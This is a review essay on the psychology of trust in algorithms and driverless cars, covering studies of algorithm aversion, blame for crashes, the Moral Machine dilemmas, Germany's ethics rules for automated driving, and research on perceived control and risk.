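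When human officers were presented as the convention, people rated the algorithm's failure 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure 4.23. When algorithms were presented as the convention, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mostly because people judged the human more harshly, while their judgment of the algorithm barely changed. Familiarity may therefore remove much of the machine's disadvantage without making people much more tolerant of its errors. Across the paper's two studies, changing which method was presented as the convention had a stronger effect on which one people recommended for the future than on how they rated failures, and it could even turn them against the human.

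Some distrust of machines has nothing to do with mistakes. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists five mechanisms, including "asymmetrical forgiveness" and the desire for agency. A machine could frustrate that desire without ever making an error.

### When one system fails, others lose trust

People who see a machine fail may also lower their opinion of other machines. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and tested it in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky.

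On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in computing, so ignorance of technology is unlikely to be the cause. In another of the studies, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored well generalised from the failure as much as those who scored badly.

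The researchers argue that people see algorithms as all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people who do the same job (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. In a further experiment, the researchers tested this explanation by telling some participants that the states' algorithms were built by different contractors and had little in common. Among those participants, the gap between algorithm and person almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained.

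The gap also disappeared when the second state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, which Longoni and colleagues describe as human oversight. The experiment shows that this oversight reassures the public, but not whether the person would catch the errors.

Transference, in which people judge one algorithm by another's mistakes, can affect what they say they would do. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits said they would be less likely to apply for those benefits, if their own state used an algorithm, than parents who read the same story about a person. Families who acted on this reluctance could miss out on money they needed.

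Generalising from one machine to another is sometimes reasonable. Two officials in different states make separate errors, but cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same software, so a fault in one is good evidence that the others have it too. It is much weaker evidence about a rival company's cars. Public opinion of Tesla's service in Austin suggests that some Texans distinguish between companies in this way.

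### When people prefer the machine

In many experiments, people prefer the algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore named this tendency algorithm appreciation in a 2019 paper, which Longoni and colleagues cite as finding that people favour algorithms for numerical estimates. This preference is compatible with the 2015 results, because someone can trust a machine more at first and still abandon it more quickly after a mistake. In those studies, control groups that had not yet seen any errors were more confident in the model than in the human.

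Two large meta-analyses from 2025 pooled the results of many experiments to try to explain when each tendency is stronger. Both measure preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value here means people preferred the human.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies covering more than 80,000 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't need to be personal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer meets only the first, because patients want a doctor to consider their particular circumstances.

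In one check on the main results, reported in the paper's supplement, the average effect was d = 0.20 in favour of AI for tasks that met both conditions, meaning that people thought AI capable and personal treatment didn't matter. The average was −0.36 where people thought AI capable but wanted personal treatment, and −0.70 where they thought it less capable and personal treatment didn't matter. The results varied a great deal within each category, so a new study could well find that people prefer the human even for a task that meets both conditions.

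People can also disagree about whether a decision needs personal attention, depending on which side of it they are on. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see screening CVs as routine work that a machine does better, while applicants want someone to consider them as individuals. The recruiter resembles an operator and the applicant is the person affected, so a survey of recruiters would miss most of the objection.

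Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, they found a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings were normally distributed, a random person judging a human would give a higher rating than a random person judging an AI about 56% of the time. The aversion weakened over time, nearly to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgements of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that some of the older findings were due in large part to artificial experiments.

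Transport was an exception. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses there and in public safety than in business and management. This may help explain why distrust of fully automated cars grew somewhat in American surveys while aversion to AI in general faded in experiments. The surveys also asked a different question from the experiments, since a person can think a machine is as competent as a human and still be afraid to ride in it.

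The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, but according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Qin and colleagues found that people liked tangible robots better than intangible algorithms. The results may differ because the two teams included different robots. MIT Sloan's example, a robot that serves food in a restaurant, can do little harm. A driverless car also has a body, but it carries people at speed, so the finding about robot waiters probably doesn't apply to it.

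### The same crash with a different driver

Blame is a judgment about what a driver did, while trust is an expectation about what the driver will do next. Several teams have measured one or both by describing the same crash to different people and changing only whether a person or a machine was driving.

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023), 206 British participants imagined themselves as passengers in six incidents. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves, misses the child and hits a parked car. Half the participants read that the driver was an advanced autonomous system with an impeccable safety record, and the other half read that it was an experienced person with an equally good record.

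In five of the six incidents, people blamed the machine more than the human driver for a collision, but not for a near miss. In the other incident, where people crossed the road near a bus, they blamed the human driver more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human to foresee that passengers getting off a bus may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster when something happens without warning.

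A further test on another 200 people added or removed signs that a pedestrian was about to step into the road. For example, the pedestrian might be facing the road and looking both ways, or facing away from it. People tended to blame the human driver more when the signs were clear and the machine more when they were weak. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, so the test needs repeating. If the result is right, people blame each driver for failing at what they think that driver should be good at, rather than holding machines to a higher standard across the board.

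Trust followed a less even pattern than blame. After an accident, people trusted the human driver more than the autonomous system, although the difference was smaller when there had been clear warning signs. In the first experiment, trust in the autonomous system after an incident was strongly correlated with people's earlier trust in driverless cars, at about 0.6. The equivalent correlations for human drivers ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. People apparently judged the human by that person's driving and the car largely by their opinion of driverless cars, which fits the idea that they see machines as all alike.

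In January 2026, the same research group (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues) published three more experiments in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* The experiments compared human-driven and driverless vehicles that crossed the centre line to avoid a hazard or keep traffic moving. When the line was solid and crossing was illegal, people blamed the driverless car more and trusted it less for the same manoeuvre. When the line was broken and crossing was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

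This puts a robotaxi company in a difficult position. The woman who was followed in her robotaxi might have preferred it to run a red light. But if it had run the light and hit someone, the public would probably have judged it more severely than a human driver who did the same.

### Two drivers, two errors

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) seem at first to have found the opposite. They described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one who drove and another who monitored and could intervene. In some versions a person drove and a machine monitored, as in an emergency override system. In others the roles were reversed, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

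When a human and a machine shared the driving and only one made an error, people blamed that one more. When both made errors, with the driver failing to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failing to step in, people blamed the machine less than the human. The presence of a human also lowered the blame people placed on the machine, which averaged 75.6 on a 100-point scale when the machine drove alone, 59.5 when it drove and a person monitored it, and 48.5 when a person drove and the machine monitored.

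The finding held up in five studies, but the size of the effect varied. The human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, around 11 more in a version written like a newspaper report, and only 2.6 more in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar reports. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but the 2.6-point figure should count most because it comes from the best sample.

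Awad and colleagues worried that the public would be too easy on manufacturers. If juries blame the inattentive person in the driver's seat, courts will put less pressure on companies to improve their cars, so the researchers suggested that national safety rules might have to supply that pressure instead. They expected the public to be too harsh on manufacturers when a machine overrides a human who was driving correctly and causes a death, because only the machine is at fault.

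The results are easier to reconcile when we consider who could be blamed. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, no human shared the driving with the machine, though people could still blame others, such as a pedestrian. In the dual-error cases, a person was supposed to prevent the crash and failed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. But in those studies, blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was a human or a machine.

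A study's wording can also create a difference. Zhang and colleagues note that one earlier study, which found more blame for the automated system, described the machine as having a "malfunction" and the human as inattentive. Participants may have been responding to these different faults rather than to the kind of driver.

The shared-control experiments are the better guide for a Level 2 car, and they suggest that people will put much of the blame on the supervising driver when both the driver and the car fail. A robotaxi has no supervisor in the car, so the public is more likely to blame the machine or the company. People could also blame remote staff who had given the car bad advice, but neither set of experiments included such staff.

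People can lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake, even when the machine's mistake makes them less angry. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people were less morally outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and were more forgiving of companies whose algorithms had caused harm. Someone who doesn't think a machine can be wicked may still not want to depend on it again.

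## Why do people object to machines making moral decisions?

Some people would object to a machine deciding who lives or dies even if they expected it to decide well. Much of algorithm aversion concerns mistakes, so a better record should weaken it, but that would not obviously answer the objection that a machine should not make such decisions at all. Anyone who does let a machine decide must also say whose values it should follow, and people disagree about that too.

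### Thinking and feeling

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In Study 1, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half that an autonomous computer program would. They then rated how appropriate this was and whether it should be forbidden. On a five-point scale of permissibility, the driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

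The difference was 1.60 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person judging the driver would give a higher score than one judging the program about 87% of the time. The comparison probably favors the driver, because human drivers already make these decisions and hardly anyone thinks of forbidding them to. The program's score was just below the middle of the scale, so the average participant was closer to undecided than to wanting a ban.

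To explain the gap, Bigman and Gray turned to mind perception, the extent to which people believe that something can think and feel. Psychologists call the ability to think "agency", which includes reasoning, planning and carrying out intentions. They call the ability to feel "experience", which includes pain, fear and compassion. Philosophers have long held that anyone who makes moral decisions must have agency. Bigman and Gray suspected that ordinary people also require experience, perhaps because someone who has never felt pain cannot fully understand what it means to cause it.

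In Study 2, either a supercomputer called CompNet or a committee of experts and community representatives decided which prisoners to release on parole. Participants rated CompNet 1.80 for permissibility and the committee 3.42. They apparently thought the computer could think to some extent but feel almost nothing, rating it 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

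The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They measured how much less mind people saw in the computer, and how strongly seeing more mind in a decision-maker was associated with willingness to let it decide. Multiplying these two figures gives the part of the gap that perceived mind can account for. In Study 2, agency accounted for about 0.8 points of the 1.6-point gap and experience for about 0.2, leaving about 0.6 that neither accounted for.

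Mediation analysis can't establish causation, since people who already dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason. A further experiment addressed this by varying the decision-maker's mental capacities directly. Participants read about a human officer, Colonel Jones, who had a high or low capacity for thought (agency) and for feeling (experience), and rated how permissible it was for him to decide on a drone strike. The ratings averaged 3.27 when his agency was high and 2.71 when it was low, and the effect of experience was almost as large. People therefore seem to care about both capacities, at least in a human.

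Having feelings can also count against a decision-maker, because people with feelings can be prejudiced. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews evidence that groups who expect biased treatment from humans may be the least averse to letting machines decide.

### Successful operations and expert machines

To check whether people object only because they expect a machine to choose badly, Bigman and Gray told participants how the decision turned out. In one story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants rated the decision to operate as less permissible when a computer made it than when a doctor did, both when the operation killed the child (1.91 versus 2.81) and when it succeeded (2.71 versus 3.43).

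The same happened with a missile strike that killed either a terrorist or four children on their way to school. Success made people more accepting of both the officer and the computer, but it did not significantly change the gap between them.

A good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was sound, because even a reckless decision can turn out well by luck. Someone could be glad that the child recovered and still think the computer was more likely than the doctor to get the next case wrong. Study 9 addressed this better by giving success rates. When the doctor's and the computer's decisions both had good outcomes 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. Concern about errors can't explain why so few chose it, unless participants disbelieved the figures.

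When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, most participants (72%) chose the computer. A large enough difference in performance can evidently overcome the aversion. Even so, 28% chose the doctor, who failed five times as often.

That result depended on participants seeing the two decision-makers side by side. In another version, each participant rated only one, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% then made no significant difference to the ratings. An expert computer received an average rating of 2.63 and an ordinary doctor 2.94, a gap just short of statistical significance. This matters for driverless cars because passengers rarely see a car's safety record next to a human driver's when they decide whether to get in.

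The researchers also tried making the computer seem to have feelings. In one version it spoke expressively and described its emotions, and in the other it spoke flatly and said it had none. The expressive version raised the computer's score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, which is still low, but did not make people significantly more willing to let it decide. People may have found an emotional computer creepy, and a more convincing one might do better or worse.

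People were more willing to accept a machine that advised a human than one that decided alone. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the operation, 4 chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. When a car must brake within a fraction of a second, there is no time for a human to consider a computer's advice.

Bigman and Gray did not test whether the aversion is specific to morality. All their stories involved grave decisions about other people's lives or freedom, and they included no comparison with a non-moral decision, such as a computer choosing a delivery route. Some of what they measured may therefore be the general preference for human judgement. The equal-record result suggests that accuracy doesn't fully explain the aversion, but it doesn't show that the rest is due to morality.

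### The car that would sacrifice its passenger

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys to ask Americans what they would want a driverless car to do if it could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

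Participants still thought the sacrifice was moral when they imagined a relative in the car with them, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several programs. The median given to a program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people was 50 both when they judged its morality and when they considered it for other people's cars, but 33 when they considered buying a car with it.

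This is a social dilemma, not simply hypocrisy. In a social dilemma, each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose a million people each own a driverless car and also walk along the same streets. Every year, a hundred of the cars have to kill either their one passenger or ten pedestrians. If all the cars sacrifice their passengers, a hundred people die, so each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. Protecting the passengers instead would kill a thousand people and raise each person's risk to 1 in 1,000.

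Everyone is therefore safer if all the cars sacrifice their passengers. But an owner who switches to a protective car escapes the 1 in 10,000 risk of dying as a passenger, while the extra danger to pedestrians is spread over a million people, at about 1 in a billion each. Switching benefits the owner whatever everyone else does, but if every owner switches, they all face ten times the original risk.

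Governments often deal with social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as some do with vaccination. Most participants opposed doing this for driverless cars. Their median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a rule meant to save lives might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would keep driving themselves for longer and so miss the cars' other safety benefits. They added that they had measured opinion at the very start of the public debate and that these views might not last.

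Robotaxi passengers buy a ride rather than a car, and the company chooses the software for its whole fleet, so an individual passenger can't order a more protective version. But the company earns money from passengers, not pedestrians, which gives it a reason to favour the people inside. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a study in which people from the industry had a stronger preference for saving passengers than the general public did.

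### Forty million decisions

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website that presented moral dilemmas about driverless cars as a kind of game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 scenarios in which a car was about to crash and could either stay on course or swerve. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

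The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often users spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else. Users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%, a difference of 49 percentage points. Their other strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They also had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and people of higher social status.

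The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted mostly of Latin America, along with France and some places it had influenced.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives. People in poorer countries and in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they saw more rule-breaking in daily life. The clusters and countries differed mostly in how much each factor mattered.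 A manufacturer could find it hard to justify selling cars programmed to weigh an old person's life differently on each side of a border.

Users of the Moral Machine website chose to visit it, so even a sample of millions does not represent their countries. "The Moral Machine Experiment" reports that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the game measured something real about national values, but it can't show that the average answers match those of each country's population.

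### An option to treat everyone equally

A more damaging criticism is that users could not refuse to discriminate. If a scenario put a man on one side and a woman on the other, users had to choose which one would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about 2,350 people in Britain and the United States how to program driverless cars. Some had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% of them chose to save the women. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% of them did.

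In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team objected to Bigman and Gray's wording because the first two options mentioned killing while the third did not. They argued that the third option could just as accurately have been described as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, which would have been much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, which said the car would decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

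The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from a page where users could set their priorities with sliders, on which the middle position meant equal treatment. The final positions for 585,531 users confirmed the preferences for saving more lives, the young and people who crossed legally. For social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same users had tended to spare higher-status characters in the game.

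| Whom should the car spare? | Moral Machine choices | Survey with an equal-treatment option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people or fewer | Strong preference for more | More people | More people |
| Young or old | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equal treatment | The young |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Preference for the law-abiding | Equal treatment, but 53.1% favoured the law-abiding after rewording | The law-abiding |
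| Women or men | Weak preference for women | 97.9% chose equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Higher or lower status | Preference for higher status | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

The sliders are good evidence but not decisive. Each one started at the game's estimate of the user's view, based on their earlier choices, so users who moved it little or not at all stayed close to that estimate. The team found the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but those users had also just played 13 rounds of choosing whom to kill, which may have influenced their answers.

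The methods produce more similar results than one would expect from the dispute. People want cars to save more lives and, when given the option, to ignore sex and status. The results differ mainly on age, where people's answers depend on the question. This may be because many people have never needed to decide whether a car should prefer a child to a pensioner, so they have no settled view.

### Germany's ethics rules

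Germany had already taken a position on age. In 2016, its transport ministry appointed a commission chaired by a former constitutional judge, whose members included philosophers, a bishop and car-industry executives. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

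Rule 9 forbids a car in an unavoidable accident to distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This conflicts with the choices people made in the Moral Machine but fits the survey in which they could choose equal treatment. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they did not argue that governments must follow public opinion. Such a backlash seems likely whatever people say about equality in surveys.

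The commission also asked whether anyone should settle such choices in advance. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either risk killing them or drive off a cliff. A human driver decides personally whether to risk death. In a highly automated car, a programmer has made that choice beforehand, in general terms and for someone else. The commission thought this would take away the driver's moral self-determination even if the programmer chose correctly. This is a philosophical version of the objection in the psychology experiments, and it also applies even when the outcome is good.

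The objection to giving up control applies less well to robotaxis. Their passengers have given up the driving anyway, and they would have no say in what an ordinary taxi driver did in an emergency either. In their review, Bonnefon and colleagues also set out an argument for delegating tragic choices to machines, because a machine does not suffer afterwards, while a person would face blame whatever they chose. But sparing the decision-maker does not help the families of pedestrians who are killed, who may still want someone to blame.

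The commission's Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable". The reasoning resembles the case for vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, each has a reason to accept it beforehand. The commission's members could not agree how far this reasoning extends to cases where several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

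The BMVI report also leaves the passenger's position unclear. According to the report, nobody may require car users to sacrifice themselves, but people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. It is hard to see how a car on the hillside road could follow both rules.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a way to combine expert and public opinion. If experts agree, policymakers should generally follow them and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree, policymakers can follow the public, provided that the public's view is consistent across research methods and not based on prejudice. By that test, the ban on using age looks sound, since the commission agreed on it and public support for sparing the young depends on how researchers ask. Saving the greater number also seems well supported, because the experts were split and the public favoured it under every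 method. The test does not clearly favour either passengers or pedestrians, because the experts were split and the public's preference was weak.

### Yellow lights and cyclists

Many researchers think these dilemmas, which are based on the trolley problem, get too much attention. In that thought experiment, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which itself used such dilemmas, acknowledges that they largely exaggerate the moral decisions cars will face. They also treat each death as certain, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities. The German commission noted that no car yet had the information to predict reliably how badly each possible crash would hurt each person.

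A driverless car may contain no rule about whom to save, such as one that ranks children above pensioners. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* discusses end-to-end systems, which are trained mainly by copying human driving. The priorities of such a system would come from the drivers it copied, including their bad habits. The paper proposes training cars to imitate the practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) of good drivers.

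Awad and colleagues anticipated the objection that such dilemmas are rare. They argued that nobody knows how often drivers face them, because those who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed. They also argued that society should agree beforehand on how to resolve these cases, however rare they are. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why rare cases should take up so much of the discussion when common ones also need an answer.

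A car passing between a cyclist and a truck has to choose how much room to leave on each side. Moving away from the cyclist makes the cyclist a little safer and the passenger a little less safe. Nobody is hurt on almost every trip, but over millions of trips the choice affects who gets hurt. Bonnefon and colleagues use this example to argue that every action a driverless car takes can redistribute safety among the people around it. No single moment looks like a moral decision, but the values at stake are much the same as in the dramatic cases.

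Caution also conflicts with speed. A car that waits for a very large gap before joining heavy traffic protects its passenger but delays the drivers behind it, some of whom may take risks to get past. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* suggests studying how assertive a car should be in traffic, and whether it should speed for a passenger who is seriously ill or about to miss a connection. Most people would probably treat these two passengers differently, but a car would have to rely on what the passenger told it.

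Following traffic rules can conflict with courtesy. A considerate driver may cross a line to give a cyclist more room or edge past a stop line to let an ambulance through. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that people place extra blame on driverless cars that break such rules, so a company that programs its cars to be considerate may lose public approval.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to rate the behaviour of human drivers in ordinary situations from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. Different versions had the parent be caring or abusive, stop or speed up, and arrive safely or have a minor collision. The driver's character affected ratings most, with good characters averaging 5.49 and bad ones 3.10. Avoiding a collision raised ratings by about one point, and obeying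 the traffic rule made almost no difference overall.

The overall figure for rules combines two opposite results. Ethicists who watched the stories as video clips preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, by 4.94 to 3.28, while those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke it, by 5.17 to 3.79. The researchers suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that justified the violation. In a second study, students watched the scenes on a 360-degree screen, and character again had a strong and consistent influence.

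The ethicists' preferred moral theories did not significantly change how they weighed these factors. The researchers take this as a sign that engineers could program cars with shared ethical judgements. That seems optimistic, because if the same violation seems more acceptable in writing than on video, an engineer would still have to decide which judgement to use.

The finding about character may be a bigger problem for driverless cars, though Cecchini and colleagues tested only human drivers. People seem to forgive a parent who hurries through a yellow light if they think the parent is caring. A car can drive gently, and the researchers suggest people may see a driving style as a kind of character. But if people think a machine can feel almost nothing, they may not forgive it as readily when it breaks a rule for a good reason.

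## Why does giving up control feel dangerous?

A driver can brake or swerve when something worries her, while a robotaxi passenger can do little more than ask the car to pull over. Psychologists call the belief that one can influence an outcome "perceived control", whether or not the belief is true. People seem to accept more danger when they have this belief, which would make a driverless car feel riskier than an ordinary one even if both crashed equally often.

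### Chosen and imposed risks

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more danger people accept when they choose it. In his 1969 article *Social benefit versus technological risk*, he argued that society had found acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, past accident statistics should reveal which risks people accept. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for several voluntary and involuntary activities, then plotted risk against benefit.

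People appeared to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that offered a similar benefit. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so they might accept eight times the danger for twice the benefit.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. Another was motor vehicles, which are hard to classify because people choose to drive but can't choose who else is on the road.

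Otway and Cohen also objected that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, which may have differed from how dangerous people thought it was at the time. They still believed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal. The figure of 1,000 deserves little weight, but later research supports the general idea.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and some of their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies. They used nine scales, including how new each risk was and how far a person could avoid it by skill. Ratings on these scales tended to vary together in two groups, which the researchers called dread risk and unknown risk.

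Slovic made these dimensions famous in a 1987 review, "Perception of Risk", whose main figure plots 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm or poorly understood. Nuclear reactor accidents score high on both.

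Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had changed little (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.83), but control and voluntariness contributed more to dread than in the original study.

| Average rating | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (7 = controllable) | 4.41 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
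| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 2.56 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
| Deaths at once (7 = catastrophic) | 4.10 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| Familiarity (7 = old) | 5.70 | 5.47 | 3.73 |
| Perceived risk (the least risky item = 10) | 50 | 34 | 64 |
| How many times safer it should be | 7.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Neither study included driverless cars, but the ratings suggest where such cars might go on Slovic's map. Driverless cars belong much higher on unfamiliarity than ordinary cars, because they are newer and passengers know less about what could go wrong. They probably also belong somewhat higher on dread, because a passenger has about as little control as someone on an aircraft. A typical crash would still kill far fewer people than a plane crash, although a software fault could affect a whole fleet. The cars should seem less unfamiliar as they become common, but passengers will still lack control.

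The figures for aviation show that dread doesn't always lead people to reject a technology. Participants dreaded flying more than driving and felt they had less control over it, yet they thought flying was less risky. A score of 0.7 in the last row means they would have accepted flying even if it were somewhat more dangerous, but they wanted motor vehicles to be almost eight times safer. People can apparently accept a lack of control in a system they believe is very safe.

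These studies also can't isolate the effect of control. Across the 30 items, the risks that people considered uncontrollable were usually the ones they considered involuntary, with a correlation of 0.80. The averages also obscure considerable disagreement about which risks were controllable. Agreement between participants was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

People may also feel in control when they have no influence. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer published experiments on what she called the illusion of control. In the best known, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When the experimenter later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, people who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer argued that because choice usually goes with skill, being able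 to choose had led people to treat a game of chance as if skill could help.

Someone may ask a high price for her lottery ticket because she has grown attached to it or fears regretting the sale, rather than because she expects to win. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants that measured expectations more directly. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

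Driving differs from a lottery because a driver's skill affects her risk. If she has an illusion of control, it is that she overestimates this effect, for instance by forgetting that careful driving offers limited protection against an oncoming drunk driver.

### Harm from something meant to protect

Betrayal aversion is the tendency to react more strongly to harm from something meant to keep people safe than to equal harm from another source. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes experiments on it that Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants awarded fire victims larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm had started the fire than when a refrigerator had.

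Participants even accepted more risk to avoid a betrayal. They chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the first vaccine's total chance of a bad outcome was almost twice as high (2% against 1.01%).

The reaction varies between people and situations. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) found it in just over a third of 888 Americans. Koehler and Gershoff found in *Safety First?* that it weakened when people saw the risks in pictures or chose for someone else, which suggests that emotion plays a part. They had earlier defended the reaction in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their view has some merit, because people who trust a safety device often stop guarding against the danger themselves.

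Driverless cars may provoke this reaction because their makers promote them as a way to save lives. Shariff and colleagues suspect that promises to cut road deaths by 90% or more make each fatal crash feel like a betrayal. They also think such promises are too optimistic. The common figure of 94% is the share of crashes that investigators blame on human error, and using it as a forecast assumes that driverless cars would avoid all of these crashes and cause no new kinds. The researchers did not test whether the promises make people angrier, which would require showing people the same crash with and without the promise.

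### Safer than whom?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, studied how safe people want driverless cars to be without asking them to name a number. They surveyed 499 people in China, asking one group about human-driven traffic and the other about driverless traffic. Participants saw annual death rates from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million and said whether they could accept each one. The researchers then compared the rates that the same share of each group would accept.

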